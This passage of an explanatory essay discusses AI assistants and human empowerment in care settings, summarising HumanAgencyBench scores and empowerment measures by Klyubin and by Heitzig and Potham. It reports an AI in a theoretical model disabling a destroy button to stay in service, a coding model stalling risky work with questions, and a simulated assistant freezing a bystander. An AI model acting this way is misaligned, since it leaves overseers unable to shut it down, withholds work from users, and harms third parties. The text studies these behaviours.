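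Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could take an action automatically whenever the person would predictably take it. This could go badly for a ward. If a nurse has renewed a young woman's contraceptive implant ten times, the eleventh renewal is highly predictable, so an agent trained this way would arrange it without asking, and nobody would reconsider it. A predictable step can also be irreversible. To protect a ward, the agent would have to stop at decisions with serious consequences as well as at those that are hard to predict.

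### Who makes the important decisions

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether assistants leave decisions to people. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours. Twenty-five models replied to these messages, and another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the replies by subtracting points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
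|---|---|---|
| Avoid manipulating values | Puts an odd personal value ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Wants the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Wants help with a problem but not the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as a romantic one | 33.0% |
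| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

In the test of deferring decisions, the user asks the model to make a choice, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to do whatever it says. In early trials the models consistently declined to decide, so Sturgeon and colleagues added reasons why the model should, such as the user's stress. The typical model then hesitated but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored an average of 59.5 per cent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Scores also varied widely among models from the same company, with OpenAI's o3 at 48.8 per cent and its GPT-4.1 at 3.5.

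o3 marked its own answers along with the others, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave very similar marks on this behaviour, which suggests that o3's marks were not biased towards its own answers. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies across the six behaviours, and these raters agreed with one another less than o3 agreed with their average. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, so the scores describe the assistants of 2025.

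A low score doesn't always mean the model did something wrong. A friend who says "I'd take the job" hasn't taken the decision away from anyone, and a doctor who refuses to give an opinion isn't much help. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. The warning is sensible because Cursor's coding model had already learned to ask questions to put off risky work. The test also assumes the user can decide. If an AI were looking after the nineteen-year-old woman, it would first have to work out whether to defer to her, her mother or a judge.

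### Options that a ward cannot use

Klyubin's definition of empowerment assumes that people make the best possible use of their options. Researchers often use effective empowerment instead, which is based on how the person actually behaves. The two measures can differ widely for a ward. If a woman could go to any of eight rooms but always sits in the same one, her empowerment is 3 bits by Klyubin's definition, but her effective empowerment is zero. Klyubin's definition may count options she is unable to use, but effective empowerment gives a carer no reason to leave the doors unlocked.

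Neither version would have protected Ashley, whom her doctors expected never to make such choices. She could do so little that her empowerment was close to zero, and removing her womb would not have lowered it. But both versions would reward a carer for responding to her. If someone comes closer when she smiles and stops when she frowns, her behaviour affects what happens next, much as a baby's behaviour affects what its mother does.

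Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that allows for human mistakes. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability *C* that the person would achieve it if she wanted to, reduced somewhat for delay. Her power in bits is then:

power = log₂ of the sum of *C*² over all goals

Eight goals she is certain to achieve still give 3 bits. Eight goals she would achieve only half the time give log₂(8 × 0.25), or 1 bit, the same as two she is certain to achieve.

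The measure can also favour a shorter menu. Suppose a man with dementia picks the meal he wants from two dishes 80 per cent of the time, and makes more mistakes as the menu grows. Ignoring delay, Heitzig and Potham's model gives him 0.42 bits with three dishes and only 0.08 with eight, whereas Klyubin's measure gives him 3 bits with eight. Heitzig and Potham's result is much closer to what a good care home does.

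Heitzig and Potham also show that such an AI would sometimes ask for confirmation, because the person may have given an order by mistake and because an irreversible action ends her power to change her mind. In their example, someone who errs one time in ten has to confirm an order only once, since more checks would give her more chances to cancel a correct order by accident. Confirmation catches slips, but someone who doesn't understand sterilisation could still order it and confirm the order.

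They expect the AI to withhold the means of self-harm from a person who would probably use them, because an injury would leave her with less power later. That partly solves the problem of the six injuries, since a fall that leaves the man bedridden now counts heavily against open cellar stairs. But pain that passes and leaves his options intact still doesn't count, so an AI whose only goal was human empowerment would have no direct reason to treat his toothache. Balogh's simulated carer did better in this respect because its designer had listed thirst as a harm.

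### When helping one person disempowers another

A carer's power and a ward's power can conflict. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this on small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that worked only for the user. The assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way. It learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

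| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander for getting in the way. The other assistant probably had less reason to do this, because it calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random. Inaction also caused harm. When a bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant learned to leave the box where it was, because freeing the bystander did not benefit the user.

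A household could have the same problem if a mother buys an AI to help her look after her disabled daughter. The mother is the user, and the daughter may be the bystander. Locking the daughter's door would let the mother go out, so an AI that maximised the mother's options would have a reason to lock it. The obvious remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. When Yang and colleagues did this, the bystander gained in 52 per cent of the layouts where the original assistant had caused a loss, and saw no significant change in the rest. However, the user achieved fewer goals, and the researchers could offer no correct way to weight the two people.

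A plain sum also lets a large gain for the mother outweigh the loss of everything her daughter controls. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by giving extra weight to whoever has least power. At one setting of their formula, no increase in the power of three people who each start with one bit can make up for taking away a fourth person's only bit. If the daughter's only real choice is whether to accept a needle, this weighting would protect that choice very strongly. It would do less for someone like Ashley, who has almost no power to lose.

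Heitzig and Potham have so far worked out their proposal only in theory and in very simple models. One of these has a button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it. The AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people who depend on its help would lose that help permanently. An AI trained to empower people could therefore be as hard to get rid of as the motherly AI Hinton proposes.
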